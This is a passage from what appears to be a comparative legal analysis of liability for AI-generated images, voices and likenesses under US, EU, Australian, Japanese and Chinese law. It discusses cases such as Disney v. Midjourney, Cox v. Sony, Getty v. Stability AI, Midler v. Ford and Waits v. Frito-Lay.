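Claims over outputs may also be slow to litigate, because each output differs from the original in its own way. Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* points out that the studios may therefore have to argue similarity and fair use picture by picture. It quotes a lawyer, Randall McCarthy, who says a user may go on to alter the picture, and that nobody is "guilty of infringement before you’re done painting". Making an unfinished copy can also infringe, so McCarthy overstates the position,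 but his argument does suggest why a user's purpose could matter to fair use.

Midjourney sought the studios' prompts that had not produced any of the pictures in the complaint. These might have shown that generating Yoda took many attempts, as generating one of the songs did in GEMA's case against Suno. The court refused the request in June 2026. It let Midjourney ask about the studios' own dealings with AI, but only as far as they related to market harm, technical safeguards and the remedies the studios want, according to Shumaker's *AI Copyright Showdown*.

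An order of 29 September 2026 requires Midjourney to copy all the images and videos used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model into storage that the studios' lawyers control. A named person must swear that nothing is missing. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) also reports that Midjourney's motion to defeat the claim of contributory infringement was still undecided in mid-October. No court has yet ruled on whether Midjourney's pictures infringe or whether its training was fair use.

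The same studios won a first ruling against MiniMax on 22 May 2026, when Judge Stanley Blumenfeld refused to dismiss their case. MiniMax is a Chinese company whose Hailuo service makes short videos, and it advertised itself as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), the judge applied *Towle* and found that the complaint named dozens of characters distinctive enough for protection. Samples that the studios' lawyers generated made it plausible that Hailuo readily produces infringing pictures. The studios also said that the outputs often contained costumes, accessories and backgrounds that nobody had asked for, which makes it harder to treat the user as the source of the copying.

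### Sora 2 and Japanese anime

Japanese companies and officials responded to a similar problem without going to court. OpenAI released Sora 2, a video model with its own social app, on 30 September 2025. Within days, users were sharing clips of characters from *Dragon Ball*, *Pokémon*, *One Piece* and *Demon Slayer*. At first, copyright owners had to opt out if they did not want their characters to appear. On 3 October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised owners more detailed control, closer to an opt-in system.

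Minoru Kiuchi, the minister then responsible for intellectual property strategy, said the government had asked OpenAI not to do anything that might infringe copyright. At the end of October the Content Overseas Distribution Association, an anti-piracy group whose members include Studio Ghibli and Toei Animation, asked OpenAI to stop training on its members' works without permission. The association argued that Japanese law generally requires permission in advance, and that a company cannot escape liability by acting on objections afterwards. Publishers and the Japan Cartoonists Association issued a similar statement.

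The association was right about recognisable characters in outputs, since an owner's silence is not a licence in Japan or the other four systems. Its complaint about training was more doubtful, because Japan has a broad exception for computer analysis. Even for outputs, the association's argument does not establish whether OpenAI or the user who typed "Pikachu" infringed.

### Who makes the picture

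An output may involve a user who writes the prompt, an operator who runs the service, and a developer who trained the model. Midjourney is both operator and developer, while the Guangzhou website was only an operator. Whoever makes an infringing copy is directly liable, and in the United States that liability does not depend on knowledge or intent. Direct liability therefore depends largely on who the law treats as the maker of a generated picture.

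Courts faced a similar question about remote video recording services, in which a customer chose a programme and pressed a button, and equipment in the company's building recorded it. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the federal appeals court in New York held that the customer made the copy, like someone using a photocopier in a shop. Japan's Supreme Court decided in 2011 that the operator made it, because customers could not have recorded anything if the operator had not received the broadcasts and fed them to the recorders. Australia's Full Federal Court held in 2012 that the phone company Optus had made its customers' recordings of football matches, either alone or together with them. The EU's Court of Justice held in *VCAST* (2017) that such a service also communicated the programmes to the public, so it needed the broadcasters' permission.

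An image generator looks more like the maker of the copy than any of those recorders did. Midjourney's user types a few words and the company's model supplies details such as Yoda's ears, whereas a photocopier's user brings the book. This is the best argument for direct liability, and it may be strong enough even under the American approach, which requires the defendant to have done more than run an automatic system. Midjourney can answer that nobody at the company chose to draw Yoda. American courts have not settled the point, although Blumenfeld let the studios' direct claims against MiniMax go ahead.

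Users can be liable as well. Alcon, which produced *Blade Runner 2049*, refused to let Tesla use images from the film at a promotional event. It says Tesla and Elon Musk then used an AI image generator to make a substitute within hours. Tesla and Musk argued that the picture was not similar enough and that using it was fair, but Loeb & Loeb's *Alcon Entertainment LLC v. Tesla Inc* (2026) reports that the court refused to dismiss the claim. As of April 2026, DLA Piper knew of no case in the EU or China in which a court had held a user liable for an AI output.

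### Cox v. Sony

American copyright owners can also sue a company for its customers' infringement. One ground is contributory infringement, which the Supreme Court first recognised in 1911 in a case about a film of *Ben-Hur*. The producer, Kalem, hired someone to read the novel and write descriptions of scenes, filmed actors performing them, and sold the film to middlemen who supplied cinemas. The Court held that showing the film dramatised the book without permission, and that Kalem was liable for the cinemas' shows because it had advertised the film to their owners for that purpose.

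The Supreme Court narrowed this ground sharply on 25 March 2026. Record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices about subscribers sharing music illegally. Over two years Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion, but the Court ruled unanimously for Cox. Ochoa (2026) explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that a provider is now liable for contributory infringement only if it intended its service to be used to infringe, and that knowing customers infringe is not enough. A copyright owner can prove intent in two ways, by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or that it tailored the service to infringement, meaning that the service has no other substantial use.

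Lower courts had used a broader test for more than fifty years, under which a company was liable if it knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had no good reason to rule out other forms of liability, such as knowingly helping someone to infringe. Ochoa agrees with her and also objects that the majority treated a service like a product. A company that sells a video recorder may never deal with the buyer again, whereas a service provider can learn what a particular customer is doing and has to decide whether to keep serving them. The objection is stronger for image generators, because their operators process every prompt and produce every picture.

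Midjourney asked for judgment on the contributory infringement claim in July 2026, following a strategy that Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court’s decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (2026) describes as successful for OpenAI. According to McKool Smith, several claimants in the New York cases against OpenAI and Microsoft had been dropping such claims, although news publishers wanted to argue that Microsoft had tailored its systems to infringement. Midjourney said the studios had not alleged that it affirmatively encouraged infringement (MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026)). The studios replied that *Cox* still allows claims against those who intentionally promote infringement (Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*).

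MiniMax could not use *Cox* in the same way. Its advertisements showed the studios' superheroes, and Offit Kurman describes sponsored tutorials on how to make clips such as "Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in the park." If the studios prove this, it is encouragement much like Kalem's. A service that only answers prompts and never advertises with other people's characters is much safer, even if its managers know what many subscribers ask for.

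Two other early rulings favor copyright owners more than *Cox* might suggest. In one, authors alleged that NVIDIA had given customers scripts for downloading a dataset that contained pirated books. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) explains that the judge considered the scripts separately from the general toolkit they came with and found it plausible that they had no lawful use. By the same reasoning, an American court could treat a LoRA trained only to draw Ultraman as tailored to infringement, although the general image model it attaches to is not.

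In the other ruling, a photographer said that X had ignored more than a hundred takedown notices about his pictures. The judge let his claims continue, distinguishing *Cox* because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. The ruling is hard to reconcile with Ochoa's reading of *Cox*, under which knowing about specific infringing files is not enough for liability without some step to promote infringement.

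*Cox* did not change vicarious liability, the other ground for suing over customers' infringement. It applies to a company that can control the infringement and benefits from it financially, whether or not the company knows about it. An operator that can filter its outputs has considerable control. The financial benefit is harder to prove, because the appeals court in Cox's case held that a flat monthly fee did not count when customers would have paid it anyway. Midjourney denies profiting from infringement, although Graphic Policy puts its 2023 revenue at $200 million. The studios would need evidence that people subscribe to Midjourney partly because they can generate characters such as Yoda.

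In the United States, an operator is not liable for contributory infringement merely because it has no filters, though a court may count their absence alongside other evidence that it encouraged infringement. Good filters reduce the number of infringing pictures, but they are no defence to a claim of direct infringement over those that get through. The DMCA's takedown procedure can protect an operator for hosting a gallery of users' pictures, but probably not for generating them.

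### Filters, notices and knowledge elsewhere

Australian law makes a person liable for authorising someone else's infringement. Courts must consider the defendant's power to prevent the infringement, the defendant's relationship with the infringer, and whether the defendant took reasonable steps to prevent or avoid it. In *University of New South Wales v Moorhouse* (1975), the High Court held a university liable because it had put photocopiers in its library without adequate warnings or supervision. In *Roadshow Films v iiNet* (2012), the same court cleared an internet provider that had ignored film companies' notices. The provider had no control over the file-sharing system its customers used, and could do little except disconnect them.

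An AI operator resembles the university more than the internet provider, because it supplies both the machine and, in a sense, the books. It can also filter prompts and pictures without disconnecting users. If an operator received a detailed notice about a character and did nothing, that would therefore count against it, while a serious filter would help show that it had taken reasonable steps. Australia's safe harbour mainly covers telecommunications companies and institutions such as libraries and schools, so most AI companies cannot rely on a takedown procedure like the DMCA's.

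In the EU, liability often depends on whether the operator has communicated the work to the public. The Court of Justice held in *YouTube and Cyando* (2021) that a platform does not do so merely because users upload infringing videos. It does if it knows of a specific infringing file and fails to remove it promptly. It also does if it knows, or ought to know, in a general sense that users infringe through its service, and does not take the technical measures expected of a diligent operator. A platform can also be liable for promoting infringement.

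That test fits a gallery of users' pictures but fits the generator itself less well, because the user has uploaded only a prompt. In the disputes over GEMA's songs, the Munich court treated OpenAI and Suno, rather than the people who wrote the prompts, as responsible for what the models produced. In April 2025 a Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a chatbot communicates a news article to the public when its answer displays parts of the article. Rosati thinks that both users and providers may be liable, and that a provider's terms may fail to protect it. A clause that puts all the risk on users does not bind Disney, which never agreed to it, and may be unenforceable against the users too.

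Japan's 2024 guidance from the Agency for Cultural Affairs says the user is normally the one who makes the infringing copy. But courts there can treat an operator as the maker, as they did with the remote recorders, and the guidance lists factors that make this more likely. These include that the service often produces infringing pictures, and that the operator knows this is likely but takes no technical measures to prevent it. An operator with effective measures is less likely to be liable, even if a user deliberately gets an infringing picture out of the model. OpenAI's promise of tighter controls for Sora 2 was therefore useful to it legally as well as diplomatically. Japan's Supreme Court limited the treatment of operators as makers in 2022, when it held that a music school was not responsible for performing the songs its students played in lessons.

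China's Civil Code makes an online platform jointly liable with a user if it knew or should have known of the infringement and did not take the necessary measures. After receiving a proper notice, the platform must act or share liability for the further harm. The Hangzhou courts applied this kind of reasoning to user-made LoRAs. Under the Guangzhou court's approach, an operator that generates the picture itself may infringe before it receives any notice, and its precautions mainly affect whether it was at fault and must pay damages. Courts could therefore reach different results for the same service, depending on whether they consider the hosted LoRA or the picture the service made with it.

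### A plumber in a red cap

Suppose a subscriber to an image service types "a plumber in a red cap". The service returns a picture of a short man with a round nose, a thick moustache, blue overalls, white gloves and an M on his cap. This is Mario, the hero of Nintendo's video games. The company that runs the service also trained the model on pictures of Mario from the internet, and it has no licence. Its filter blocks the word "Mario", which the user did not type.

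Nintendo should be able to show in all five systems that this picture reproduces or adapts protected drawings, even though Mario never stood in exactly that pose in a game. The model supplied everything that makes the picture Mario. Anyone may draw a plumber in a red cap, so nobody would have infringed if the service had returned a tall woman in a baseball cap mending a sink.

A user who only views the picture privately faces little legal risk. Japan, China and many EU countries allow some copying for private use, although in the EU the source must be lawful, and an American court might well find fair use. Australia has no general private-use exception, but a lawsuit over a single picture viewed privately is unlikely. The private-use exceptions no longer help if the user paints the picture on a business van. Not having named Mario in the prompt would be a poor excuse for a user who could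 recognize him, and in the United States it would not prevent liability.

The operator's position varies more:

- **In the United States**, Nintendo's best claim is that the company made the picture itself. After *Cox*, a contributory claim would probably fail unless the company had advertised with Mario or other famous characters.
- **In Australia**, Nintendo could argue that the company made the copy or authorised it. The company controls the model and could have done more than block one name.
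- **In the EU**, a court that followed the Munich judges would hold the company responsible for the model's output, especially as the prompt contained so little of Mario.
- **In Japan**, the harmless prompt makes it difficult to put the blame on the user. If such prompts often produce Mario, the company is likely to count as the maker.
- **In China**, the Guangzhou ruling is very close. That operator's filter failed because "Tiga" still produced Ultraman, and here ordinary words produce Mario.

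If the user typed "Mario", was refused, and then got the picture by describing the moustache, gloves and overalls, the user is clearly more to blame. In Japan and Australia, that would help the operator considerably, provided the filter usually worked. It would help less against a claim of direct infringement in the United States, where the operator's good intentions are not a defence, though it would strengthen the argument that the user made the copy.

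If a different company had trained the model, the result could depend on whose computers ran it. The argument that the operator made the copy also applies to a developer that generates pictures on its own servers for other companies' websites. The licensee in Guangzhou did not sue the developer, so the court did not need to consider that argument. A developer that only publishes a model for people to download does not generate the picture on the van. Under *Cox*, it would probably not be liable for the van owner's infringement either, because a general image model has many lawful uses, but it may still be liable for copying Nintendo's pictures in training.

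A letter from Nintendo would weaken the operator's position in most of these legal systems, because the operator could no longer say that it did not know. It would then need a better filter. Blocking the words "plumber" and "red cap" would also block legitimate requests for pictures of plumbers, so the operator would probably have to check each finished picture for Mario before showing it to the user.

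## Trade marks, passing off and unfair competition

The user who painted Mario on a business van may also have a trade mark problem. Nintendo could argue that people who see the van are likely to think the business is connected with Nintendo, and it would not need to compare the two drawings feature by feature. Trade mark law, passing off and unfair competition statutes mostly deal with mistakes about who supplies or endorses something. Some of them also stop people from exploiting the reputation of a famous sign, even when nobody is mistaken. Imitation alone is seldom enough for a claim. If someone openly sold a picture of the football match in the illustrator's style as his own work, buyers would know who made it, and the illustrator would probably have no claim of this kind in any of the five systems.

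### False endorsement

In the United States, a person can sue for false endorsement under section 43(a) of the Lanham Act. They must show that the defendant used their name, face or some other identifying feature in a way likely to confuse the public about whether that person had approved a product. *The Voice Behind The Brand* (Rogers, 2025) explains that such a claim depends more on what consumers believe than on who owns the voice.

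Rogers's example is the singer Tom Waits. Frito-Lay wanted a radio advertisement for Doritos in the style of his song "Step Right Up", and its advertising agency hired a singer who could imitate his gravelly voice. In *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), the Ninth Circuit upheld the jury's finding of false endorsement but struck out the damages for that claim because they duplicated those Waits had won under state law for the imitation of his voice.

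Waits won under section 43(a) because the imitation was in an advertisement. If the same singer had recorded his own songs in that gravelly voice, Waits would have had no claim under the section unless the packaging or publicity suggested that Waits was involved. Lehrman and Sage's claims under the same section failed because their voices were the product Lovo sold.

### Style as trade dress

Trade dress is the look of a product or its packaging when buyers recognise it as a sign of who made the product, as with the Coca-Cola bottle. People also recognise artists by their style, so some artists and dealers have argued that a style can be trade dress.

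In *Hughes v. Design Look* (1988), Andy Warhol's estate tried to stop a company from selling a calendar of his pictures. A federal judge in Manhattan refused, and did not accept that the pictures served as the estate's trade mark. In *Romm Art v. Simcha* (1992), Romm Art distributed prints from Itzchak Tarkay's "Women and Cafes" series, and Simcha sold another artist's pictures of similar women in similar settings. A different New York federal judge ordered Simcha to stop until trial because buyers were likely to confuse the two artists' pictures.

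The facts partly explain the difference, since the calendar contained real Warhols while Simcha sold look-alikes. But *Romm Art* is hard to defend as a general rule. It gave one artist's dealer control over a combination of subject and manner, and trade mark rights can last for ever. The Supreme Court has since held, in *Wal-Mart v. Samara Brothers* (2000), that a product's design is trade dress only if buyers have come to associate it with a single source. The claimant must also show that competitors do not need the design to compete. This is hard for a painter to show, because her palette and brushwork are much of what people pay for.

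### Midjourney's list of artists

Sarah Andersen, a cartoonist, and several other artists are testing the trade dress theory against AI. Their lawsuit, *Andersen v. Stability AI*, is mostly about copyright in the pictures used to train image models, but five of them also sued Midjourney under the Lanham Act. Judge William Orrick's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2024), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out their allegations. The five allege that Midjourney's chief executive posted a list of 4,700 artists, including them, on the chat service Discord and promoted it as showing the styles the product could produce. They also allege that Midjourney published users' pictures in a "showcase" along with the artists' names.

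The artists said this falsely suggested that they endorsed Midjourney. Midjourney answered that the list contained nothing false, since nobody denied that its model could recognise these artists' work. Orrick let the claim go ahead. He wanted evidence on whether a reasonably prudent consumer would be misled and whether the list was truthful comparative advertising.

The trade dress claim relied on CLIP, a model that links words to images and helps an image generator follow a prompt. The artists argued that CLIP worked as a trade dress database, from which Midjourney could recreate each artist's recurring visual elements and techniques. Orrick thought some of their descriptions were vague and possibly too broad, and wrote that the artists had no protection over "simple, cartoony drawings" or "gritty fantasy paintings". He acknowledged that, according to a leading treatise, courts asked whether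 trade mark law protects an artist's style "have almost uniformly said no". But he refused to dismiss the claim because he thought the older cases did not fit a product that allegedly stored such elements and was advertised with the artists' names.

Midjourney objected that it still did not know what the trade dress consisted of. Judge Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California replied, in the *Order Denying Motion for Clarification or Reconsideration* (2024), that the company could find out by asking the artists and then challenge the claim before trial.

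The endorsement claim looks stronger than the trade dress claim, because a name on a promotional list is much easier to identify than a style. A user who types an artist's name into Midjourney knows that a machine made the picture, so any confusion about its source would probably arise later, for instance when a shopper finds the picture on a poster. As more people imitate a style, it also becomes harder to prove that the public associates it with one artist.

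How the model learned the style may matter little to the false endorsement and trade dress claims. In June 2025 the artists lost a request for more of Midjourney's training data. According to Midpage's *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the court considered the data irrelevant to false endorsement and thought the trade dress comparison required only the outputs.

In the parties' *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), the artists still listed both Lanham Act claims among the questions they want the court to decide for a whole class. Deciding trade dress for a class will be difficult because each artist would have to prove what her own style consists of and who recognises it. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that Orrick will hear arguments on 29 September 2027 about the proposed class and whether any claims can be decided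 without a trial. He has set no trial date.

### Getty's watermark

The Supreme Court put another limit on section 43(a) in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003). Dastar had edited a Second World War television series whose copyright had expired and sold it on video as its own. Fox said this misrepresented the origin of the videos. The Court held that the "origin of goods" means whoever produced the physical goods, not whoever created the ideas or expression in them. Dastar had produced the videos, so its label was accurate. An artist therefore cannot use this part of the Act just because a model's output draws on her work without giving her credit.

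But *Dastar* does not help a company whose products carry someone else's trade mark. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, puts a watermark of its name across the preview copies on its website. Stability AI trained its image model, Stable Diffusion, on many of those previews, and some of the model's pictures had a distorted version of the watermark. Getty sued in California. Loeb & Loeb's *Getty Images (US), Inc. v. Stability AI, Ltd* (2026) explains that Stability called the claim a copyright complaint in disguise, barred by *Dastar*, but the court disagreed because the pictures were themselves goods and the watermark could mislead customers about Getty's relationship with Stability. Judge Trina Thompson's ruling in April also let Getty's claims for ordinary trade mark infringement and for dilution of a famous mark continue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives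 Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026). ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Thompson sets scheduling order in Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025) reports that the trial was set for January 2028.

The High Court in England has already tried a similar claim, in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). In her judgment of 4 November 2025, Justice Joanna Smith found that Stability had infringed Getty's trade marks, but only through a few pictures from early versions of the model. One picture of spaceships bore the mark of iStock, a Getty company. Smith considered both the mark and the goods identical to those in the registration, so Getty did not have to prove confusion. A picture of a Japanese temple garden bore the watermark "Getty imaiges" (CMS, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). The extra letter meant the signs were not identical, but Smith still found confusion likely.

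Stability said its users would understand where the watermarks came from. Smith agreed that technically skilled users were unlikely to think Getty had supplied the pictures. But she found that a significant proportion of these users would assume Stability had trained the model on Getty's photographs under licence. Less technical users might assume that too, or might think Getty had supplied the pictures.

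This reasoning could matter for artists, because as more AI companies buy licences, as Suno did from Warner, it becomes more reasonable to assume that a recognisable imitation is licensed. An artist would still need a protected sign, as Getty had, and a style is usually not one. The reasoning also risks being circular, since companies buy licences because people might expect them to have one, and those purchases reinforce the expectation.

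Getty could not show how many infringing watermarks British users had generated, and Smith called the number unknowable. She would not assume that the other watermarks infringed, since some were much more garbled. She also rejected the claim that Stability had exploited or damaged the marks' reputation. CMS notes that she found no intention to exploit it and no sign that customers wanted watermarked pictures. She did not decide the passing off claim because it would have added nothing.

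In the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), Smith later refused Stability permission to appeal against the trade mark findings. Stability had retired the models by then. Smith did allow Getty to appeal on a separate claim that the model itself was an infringing copy.

### A registered catchphrase

Some performers have started to register trade marks in response to AI. By January 2026 the actor Matthew McConaughey had eight US registrations, including short video clips of him and a sound mark for his catchphrase "Alright, alright, alright". The sound mark's registration describes how the pitch rises and falls across the syllables. NBC has had a sound mark for its three chimes since the 1950s.

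If a company used a clone of McConaughey saying the catchphrase to sell trucks, the registration would help him sue in federal court and perhaps persuade websites to remove the advertisement. He would still need to show that the company's use was likely to confuse people. The mark covers only one phrase spoken in a particular way. If a clone read a mortgage advertisement in his voice, with none of the registered sounds, his claim would be for false endorsement or under the right of publicity, both of which were available to him before he registered the mark. A trade mark owner must also keep using the mark in business. If he kept the clip only for use against deepfakes, he could lose the mark.

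### Reputation and product imitation in Europe

EU law protects a registered trade mark with a reputation against anyone who takes unfair advantage of it without good reason, even if nobody is confused. In *L'Oréal v Bellure* (2009), several companies sold cheap perfumes that smelled like famous ones, in similar packaging, and gave retailers lists showing which perfume each one imitated. Buyers knew they were not getting the originals. The EU's Court of Justice still held that a trader takes unfair advantage of a famous mark by using a similar mark to benefit from its appeal. It also held that EU advertising rules forbid traders to present their goods as imitations of goods bearing a protected mark.

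American law is more permissive about this. In *Smith v. Chanel* (1968), the Ninth Circuit let a perfume maker advertise its scent as a duplicate of Chanel No. 5, provided the statement was true and nobody was confused. Midjourney's list could therefore be riskier in the EU than in California if it included artists who had registered their names as trade marks and built up a reputation in those marks. The objection to *L'Oréal* is that it can stop a trader from telling customers something true and useful. The imitation itself may be legal, since the Court did not say that the companies had to change their scents.

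Germany also has a specific rule on product imitation in section 4(3) of its Act against Unfair Competition. A trader may generally imitate a competitor's product if no patent, copyright or similar right covers it. The imitation becomes unfair if the trader causes avoidable deception about who made the product, unreasonably exploits or damages its reputation, or dishonestly obtained the knowledge needed to imitate it. The original must also have features that point to its commercial origin or special qualities. German courts consider these factors together, so the other factors can be weaker when the copy is very close and the original is very distinctive.

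The owner of the rights in Pippi Longstocking also relied on this rule against the supermarket that had advertised carnival costumes. In 2015, two years after the copyright ruling, Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the unfair competition claim as well. It accepted that the rule could protect a fictional character, but thought the costumes had too little in common with Pippi. The court also declined to apply the Act's general ban on unfair practices instead.

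### Crocodile Dundee in Australia

Australia's High Court refused in *Moorgate Tobacco v Philip Morris* (1984) to recognise a general claim for unfair competition. Claimants instead rely on passing off, which requires proof of reputation, misrepresentation and damage, or on the statutory ban on misleading conduct in trade, now in section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law.

Both claims have succeeded against imitations of a film character. In *Crocodile Dundee* (1986), Paul Hogan played a bushman who wears a hat trimmed with crocodile teeth and carries a large knife. In *Hogan v Koala Dundee* (1988), souvenir shops in Queensland used the name "Dundee" and a picture of a koala dressed in much the same way. The Federal Court ordered them to stop. The judge thought it artificial to ask whether shoppers believed Hogan had granted a licence, and considered it wrong for the shops to appropriate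 the character's appeal. This reasoning goes beyond ordinary passing off and is hard to reconcile with *Moorgate*.

*Pacific Dunlop v Hogan* (1989) was a more conventional case. A television advertisement for shoes parodied the scene in *Crocodile Dundee* in which Dundee meets a mugger and produces a bigger knife. A different actor wore similar clothes, and shoes replaced the knives. The Full Federal Court ruled for Hogan by two votes to one, because viewers were likely to assume a commercial connection with him or the film. The dissenting judge thought viewers would take it as a joke.

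Neither business had copied any film footage. A company that used a video model to generate a new bushman in a hat decorated with teeth to sell boots could be liable in the same way, whatever the model was trained on and whether or not the face resembled Hogan's. The result depends on what viewers conclude, and people who see AI spoofs of films every day may become less inclined to assume that anyone gave permission. A clear disclaimer could also help the company, though a line of tiny text at the end probably would not.

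### Copy and imitation in Japan

Japan's Unfair Competition Prevention Act has separate rules for confusing signs, famous signs and copied products. The first rule prohibits using a sign similar to one that is well known to consumers if this causes confusion. A sign can be a name, a package or sometimes the look of a shop. The second rule prohibits using a famous sign as one's own, even if this causes no confusion. Nintendo relied on the Act against a Tokyo company that rented out go-karts under the name MariCar, along with Mario costumes. In 2020 the Intellectual Property High Court awarded Nintendo 50 million yen.

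The Act's third rule distinguishes a copy from an imitation more explicitly than copyright law does. For three years after a product first goes on sale in Japan, nobody may sell a copy of its form. The Act defines a copy as a product that is based on the earlier one and practically identical to it. The rule does not cover features the product needs to function. The first product's maker need not register anything or prove that the public knows the product.

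A handbag maker can therefore stop near-duplicates for three years, but not a recognisably different bag that a rival designs in the same style after studying hers. An amendment in force since April 2024 extends the rule to digital goods, such as clothes for avatars. Even if a judge treated a digital illustration as a product with a form, the fourth flooded street would probably be lawful under this rule, because the boat, the animal and the vehicle have all changed. It would still infringe copyright, which does not require near-identity.

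### China's revised law

China's revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law took effect on 15 October 2025. Article 7 forbids businesses from causing confusion with another's goods or suggesting a false connection. It protects the names, packaging and decoration of goods that have gained some influence in the market, as well as people's names, including pen names and stage names. The revision added online nicknames, social media account names, and the names and icons of apps. An AI presenter that used a famous host's nickname to sell cosmetics could fall under this article. The article does not list style or voice, but it ends with a general clause on other confusing conduct.

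Article 2 also requires businesses to act in good faith and follow business ethics, and courts sometimes use it where nothing more specific applies. In 2018, for example, a Guangzhou court decided that a novelist had not infringed copyright by giving the university students in his novel the names and some of the traits of characters from Jin Yong's martial arts novels. It still held him liable for unfair competition, because he had exploited the appeal of Jin Yong's novels. A higher court found copyright infringement as well in 2023. If courts use Article 2 this broadly, it could restrict imitations that copyright law deliberately permits.

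A dispute over two AI filters suggests a more limited use. The video app Douyin had a filter that turned people's faces into comic-book drawings, and a rival app introduced one with very similar results. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin's operator under the general clause, because the rival had taken the structure and parameters of Douyin's model. The operator had spent money on data and training, and the rival had avoided that expense. That reasoning would not have applied if the rival had collected its own drawings and trained its own model to produce the same comic-book look.

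## Rights in a person's likeness and voice

Rights in identity can cover learned imitations that copyright allows, because a court asks whether people can identify the claimant and doesn't need to find that the defendant copied a particular recording or picture. For example, a company that builds a synthetic voice only from recordings of an actor it has hired can still be liable to someone else if listeners recognise that person in the result. In the United States, the limits on these rights come largely from a few Californian cases about advertisements.

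### Midler, Waits and White

In 1985, Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial, but her agent refused. The agency had a licence for the song, so it hired Ula Hedwig, who had been one of Midler's backing singers for ten years, and told her to imitate Midler's record as closely as she could. People told both women that the result sounded exactly like Midler.

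In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), the Ninth Circuit held that a seller commits a tort under California common law by deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. California's publicity statute, section 3344 of the Civil Code, did not cover Midler's claim because the commercial used the voice of her imitator, Ula Hedwig, and the court read "likeness" to mean a visual image. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000 against Ford's advertising agency.

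Frito-Lay's advertising agency made a Doritos commercial with a Tom Waits imitator. The agency's lawyer warned that Waits might sue, but thought he would lose because nobody owns a style of music. The agency also offered Frito-Lay a version that sounded less like Waits, but Frito-Lay chose the imitation. Waits, who had publicly refused to do commercials, won $375,000 in compensation for the imitation of his voice, more than half of it for injury to his feelings, and $2 million in punitive damages.

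In *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), Frito-Lay argued on appeal that the trial judge had not properly explained to the jury how a voice differs from a style. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, because the judge had told jurors to decide whether Frito-Lay's singer had imitated Waits's voice rather than simply his style. Waits's own lawyer had also told them, correctly, that style was unprotected.

*White v. Samsung* (1992) went further, because the advertisement used neither a voice nor a human face. Samsung showed a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery beside a letter board like the one on the game show *Wheel of Fortune*. The caption joked that the show would still be running in 2012. Vanna White, who turned the letters on the show, had not agreed to the advertisement or been paid for it.

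In *White v. Samsung*, the Ninth Circuit held that a robot in a Samsung advertisement was not Vanna White's "likeness" under California's statute, but that the state's common law protects identity however an advertiser evokes it. The robot's wig and dress, together with the game-show board beside it, left little doubt that Samsung meant White. A jury later awarded her $403,000.

One judge dissented because he thought the advertisement identified a role that any woman in an evening gown could play, not White herself. When the court declined to rehear the case, Judge Alex Kozinski objected that it had given celebrities a right over anything that reminds the public of them. These objections are serious because, under *White*, a generated picture with an invented face might still infringe if its setting points to one person. The right would then begin to cover the surroundings in which a person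 became famous.

### Fame, commerce and free speech

The claim in *Midler* covers only well-known voices. The trial judge in *Waits* told the jury that a voice is widely known if many people across a fairly large area know it, and the Ninth Circuit thought juries could account for different degrees of fame in the damages. Neither California's statute nor the New York statute under which the little-known actors Lehrman and Sage sued Lovo requires fame. An unknown person who wins under the California statute can recover $750 or their actual losses, whichever is greater, plus the defendant's profits from the use.

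These rights also apply mainly to commerce. Section 3344 covers someone who knowingly uses another person's voice or likeness on or in products, or to advertise or sell them. It exempts news, public affairs and sports broadcasts, and political campaigns. The law therefore treats a comedian who imitates a politician on a news programme very differently from a company that uses the same imitation in an advertisement.

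Free speech protects many other uses, even profitable ones. In *Comedy III v. Saderup* (2001), an artist had sold T-shirts printed with his realistic charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges. The California Supreme Court asked whether the celebrity's likeness was raw material for a new creation or was itself the main thing on sale. It ruled against the artist because his skill had gone into making a faithful portrait. Two years later it ruled for DC Comics, which had turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into villainous half-human worms.

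This test is called transformative use. The court borrowed the phrase from copyright's fair use defence, but here it concerns what the defendant has done with a person's identity. In *No Doubt v. Activision* (2011), a Californian appeals court ruled for a rock band whose members appeared as realistic characters in a video game. Players could make them perform songs the band had never played, but the characters were still doing what had made the band famous. A synthetic singer that performs in a star's recognisable voice would probably fail the test too.

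### When copyright law displaces the claim

Section 301 of the federal Copyright Act pre-empts (overrides) state-law claims, including some publicity claims, whose subject matter and rights are equivalent to those of copyright. In *Laws v. Sony Music* (2006), the singer Debra Laws sued over a sample of her recording in a track by Jennifer Lopez and LL Cool J. Sony had licensed the recording from Laws's record company. The Ninth Circuit held that copyright law governed this use of her recorded performance, so she could not use publicity rights to stop it.

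Midler's case was different because Ford had not used her recording. Oddly, a company that licenses a real recording from its owner may defeat the singer's publicity claim, while one that hires an imitator may lose. But the two uses can affect the singer differently. Laws had sung the notes that Sony used, whereas an imitator or a model can imitate a singer performing words she would have refused to sing.

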